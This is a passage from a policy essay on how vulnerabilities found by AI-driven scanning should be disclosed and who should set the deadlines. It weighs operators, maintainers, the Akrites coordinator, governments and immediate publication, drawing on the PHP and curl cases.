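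An operator that sells security tools also gains when maintainers have less time, so it shouldn't be the only judge of whether its deadlines are too short. In the post that announced its shorter deadlines, Anthropic offered free scans to critical open-source projects and six free months of Claude Ultra, a subscription to its model, to eligible maintainers. The offer doesn't prove that the deadlines are a sales tactic. Google's Project Zero made a similar change, and although Google also sells AI, the CPAN security group shortened its embargo too and has no scanner to sell.

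To treat all these cases alike, the operator would have to ignore who owns the software. It would choose which programs to search using criteria published in advance, such as how many people use a program and how easily attackers can reach it. Its sales staff would not see unpublished findings. It would set the same deadlines for competitors, customers and itself, and outsiders would have to approve any exception in which it had an interest.

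An auditor could check whether the operator favours its customers when granting extensions. Suppose it grants them to 30 of the 40 customers who ask (75%), but to only 20 of the 50 other vendors who ask (40%). The gap alone wouldn't prove favouritism, because customers may have more staff and be better at showing progress. The auditor would need to compare customers with other vendors of similar size whose flaws are similarly hard to fix.

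Other participants have commercial interests too. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, complains that a security company published details of a serious flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. The writer, who works for Semgrep, a security firm that had kept the embargo, blames competition for attention. Taking the decision away from the operator would not by itself keep commercial interests out of it.

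### When the same rule protects people unequally

A disclosure rule can easily provide equal treatment without equal protection, or the reverse. Treatment is equal when every vendor and maintainer faces the same rule, and protection is equal when users are about equally safe whichever software they depend on.

Suppose a large vendor needs 10 days to fix a flaw and a volunteer needs 50. Under equal treatment, both get a 30-day deadline. The vendor's users then have 20 days to install the fix before publication, while the volunteer's users spend 20 days with a public, unfixed flaw. Giving the volunteer more time seems to make protection more equal, but the flaw would still be open for 50 days, and a maintainer's limited time doesn't slow attackers' search for it. If an engineer's help cut the repair to 25 days, the volunteer could meet the same deadline as the vendor.

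Akrites could supply some of that help. Each of Akrites' more than 20 founding members must contribute between one and ten engineers, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Twenty members would supply 20 to 200 engineers. Anthropic alone has reported flaws to 680 projects, so each engineer would have about 3 to 34 projects to look after.

A uniform deadline also applies equally to maintainers who are taking a break and those who neglect reports. curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. If an operator had tried to report a serious flaw on 1 July under a 30-day rule, the deadline would have expired on 31 July, before the maintainers were back. The operator would have had to publish the flaw anyway, but curl's users would have been safer if the operator had agreed with the maintainers on another contact for emergencies before the break.

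Anthropic applies its policy to closed-source products only where it has "appropriate authorization" for the research. A vendor can therefore avoid a report, a deadline and bad publicity by refusing, while volunteers who publish their code can get all three without having agreed to anything. Refusing also leaves the vendor's users exposed to attackers, whereas the volunteers' users may get a fix.

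Equal treatment could mean asking everyone for permission or asking nobody. If Anthropic needed permission from every open-source project, a maintainer who refused would leave users without a warning. Asking nobody could get Anthropic into legal trouble, because examining a purchased program on one's own computer may breach its licence and probing a company's live servers may be a crime. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a 2026 post on the disclose.io blog, found no legal safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of the ten US state bills it examined. The bills regulate AI developers, not researchers, but a developer worried about liability could still block legitimate work.

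Equal protection would require someone to examine the closed product too, and the vendor's customers may have the most leverage. A hospital group, though probably not a single clinic, could refuse to buy equipment unless the manufacturer allowed an independent scan and accepted the same deadlines as open-source projects.

Abandoned software has nobody to receive the report. If it gets the same deadline as other software, attackers can read about the flaw once the deadline passes, while nobody is fixing it. A longer deadline doesn't help if nobody is writing a patch. To protect users equally, someone must write one or help them switch to other software. The Linux Foundation says that Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages with no active maintainer. Some open-source developers feared that it would also take over projects that worked too slowly. *Some Changes to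 GNOME Security Tracking* (Shepherd, 2026) quotes David Wheeler's reply, which pointed to the words "has no active maintainer". The promise is therefore limited to abandoned projects, but somebody still has to distinguish these from projects whose maintainer is ill. It also excludes packages that nobody considers critical, and covers fixes only to the latest version.

Even when a patch exists, some users can't install it. PHP's October fixes covered version 8.2 and later. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them (about 15%) on versions that no longer get updates. Not every address was necessarily vulnerable. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

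Equal treatment means publishing at the same time for everyone. No delay would be long enough to protect people who will never update, and a delay would keep warnings from people who can act. To be equally protected, people who will never update need something else, such as a fix for the old version, a filter that blocks the attack or advice to disconnect the system. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline when the PHP flaws became public.

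OpenAI has raised more drastic possibilities, according to Zorz. It asked whether governments or system owners should use a flaw to break into and patch machines that they own or are allowed to manage but can no longer log in to. It also imagined a permanent scan of the internet that would warn website owners or repair their systems automatically. An owner can agree to a break-in on their own machines. The scan could protect far more people, but without the owners' consent it would be hard to distinguish from an attack, and a bad patch could disable the systems it was meant to protect.

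### Who else could decide

The ratings below compare the alternatives on four criteria. Speed is how soon users get protection, and secrecy is how well a flaw stays hidden until then. Legitimacy is whether the people affected have good reason to accept the decision. Resistance to misuse is how hard it is for the decision-maker to exploit the flaws or favour someone. The ratings are judgments, since nobody has tested these arrangements against each other.

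| Who decides | Speed | Secrecy | Legitimacy | Resistance to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, with an outside audit | Quick to report; repairs take longer | Good while few people know | Weak unless users help set the rules | Fair; an audit mostly catches abuse afterwards |
| Maintainers | Depends on staff and agreement | Good until others need the fix | Strong for their own project | Fair; they may play down embarrassing flaws |
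| Independent coordinator | Slow to start; saves work on duplicates | Risky if it collects many flaws | Good if members don't control it | Depends on who pays for it |
| Government body | Often slow, but can order agencies to act | Risky; an attractive target for spies | Strong at home, weak abroad | Poor if it also attacks other systems |
| Immediate publication | Fastest warning, perhaps with no fix | None | Mixed; everyone hears at once, ready or not | Nobody can hoard flaws, but attackers can use them |

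Maintainers have the best claim to decide about their own software, because they understand it and users have chosen to rely on it. OpenAI's plan for critical flaws, which grew out of the PHP response, gives maintainers the final say on who receives advance notice. Comparable organisations would be judged by the same criteria: whom they protect, how long they need to act and whether they can keep a secret. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a similar division of work in the PHP case, where OpenAI led the coalition and PHP's maintainers led the fixes and release.

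One weakness of this approach is that maintainers can postpone hard decisions, as PHP's earlier delay shows. An outside deadline is useful because delay then has consequences. The PHP Foundation says it has since changed its procedures so that a stuck fix would reach its leaders much sooner. Maintainers also can't rank flaws across projects. PHP's team, for example, can't know whether an operator should check a suspected flaw in PHP before one in Linux.

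An independent coordinator could make that comparison. Akrites (2026) confirmed on the oss-security mailing list that it takes in reports, removes duplicates, checks the rest, helps with fixes and coordinates publication through existing channels. Robinson estimated that 30% of the reports he had received were duplicates, so removing them could spare maintainers a lot of work.

Akrites isn't fully independent, though. Its members include AI companies that find flaws and vendors that must fix them, and they pay fees in three tiers with different benefits. Akrites should at least rule out earlier notice for higher tiers. Membership also doesn't guarantee discretion. In an open letter of 25 June, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Akrites' founding members called confidentiality "non-negotiable". One of them, Chainguard, released the PHP fix early less than four months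 later. A coordinator needs a penalty for early release, such as leaving the company out of the next advance notice.

Corbet, an editor at the Linux news site LWN, doubts that Akrites should rely on secrecy at all, for much the same reason Torvalds wanted kernel bugs found by AI to be treated as public.

Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, argues for dropping embargoes because of the burden they place on maintainers. Volunteers who fix flaws in private can't use their public testing systems or ask the community for help, and they have to remember who knows what about each flaw. Bressers adds that maintainers supply the software "as is" and don't owe strangers this work. He supports curl's decision to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public, but admits that he is speculating about the results and that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers.

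In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes posting a fix for a file-path manipulation flaw in the web library cohttp. Within minutes, requests matching the flaw appeared in his web server's logs. The timing could be a coincidence, since attackers try such tricks all the time. But his own AI agents could also find the exploit from a rough idea of the problem, which suggests that even a brief public description reveals a lot. Because a rumour can end an embargo, this is also an argument against relying on a long one.

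Immediate publication makes most sense for minor flaws, where the burden of secrecy may exceed its benefit. An operator that published its whole queue of findings would release false alarms and serious flaws together, long before maintainers could sort them.

A government body has the best claim to set binding rules, since voters can remove the people who write them. It has a weaker claim to hold the details of the flaws or decide the order in which they are handled, especially if the government's intelligence agencies could use them. It could instead require operators to submit to audits and report within fixed limits, without collecting the findings itself. The Schneier on Security essay recommends independent audits and compulsory publication of overall performance figures, which also would not require a central store of unfixed flaws.

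For findings that nobody has reported yet, an audited operator seems the least bad choice, because every alternative means telling more people or publishing the findings before anyone has checked them. That advantage shrinks once the maintainer knows, because the maintainer can judge the repair and the advance notice better than the operator can. A coordinator can step in if the maintainer is silent or the operator has a stake in the product. The operator would still need a deadline that the maintainer couldn't cancel, or a difficult fix could wait for years, as one did at PHP.
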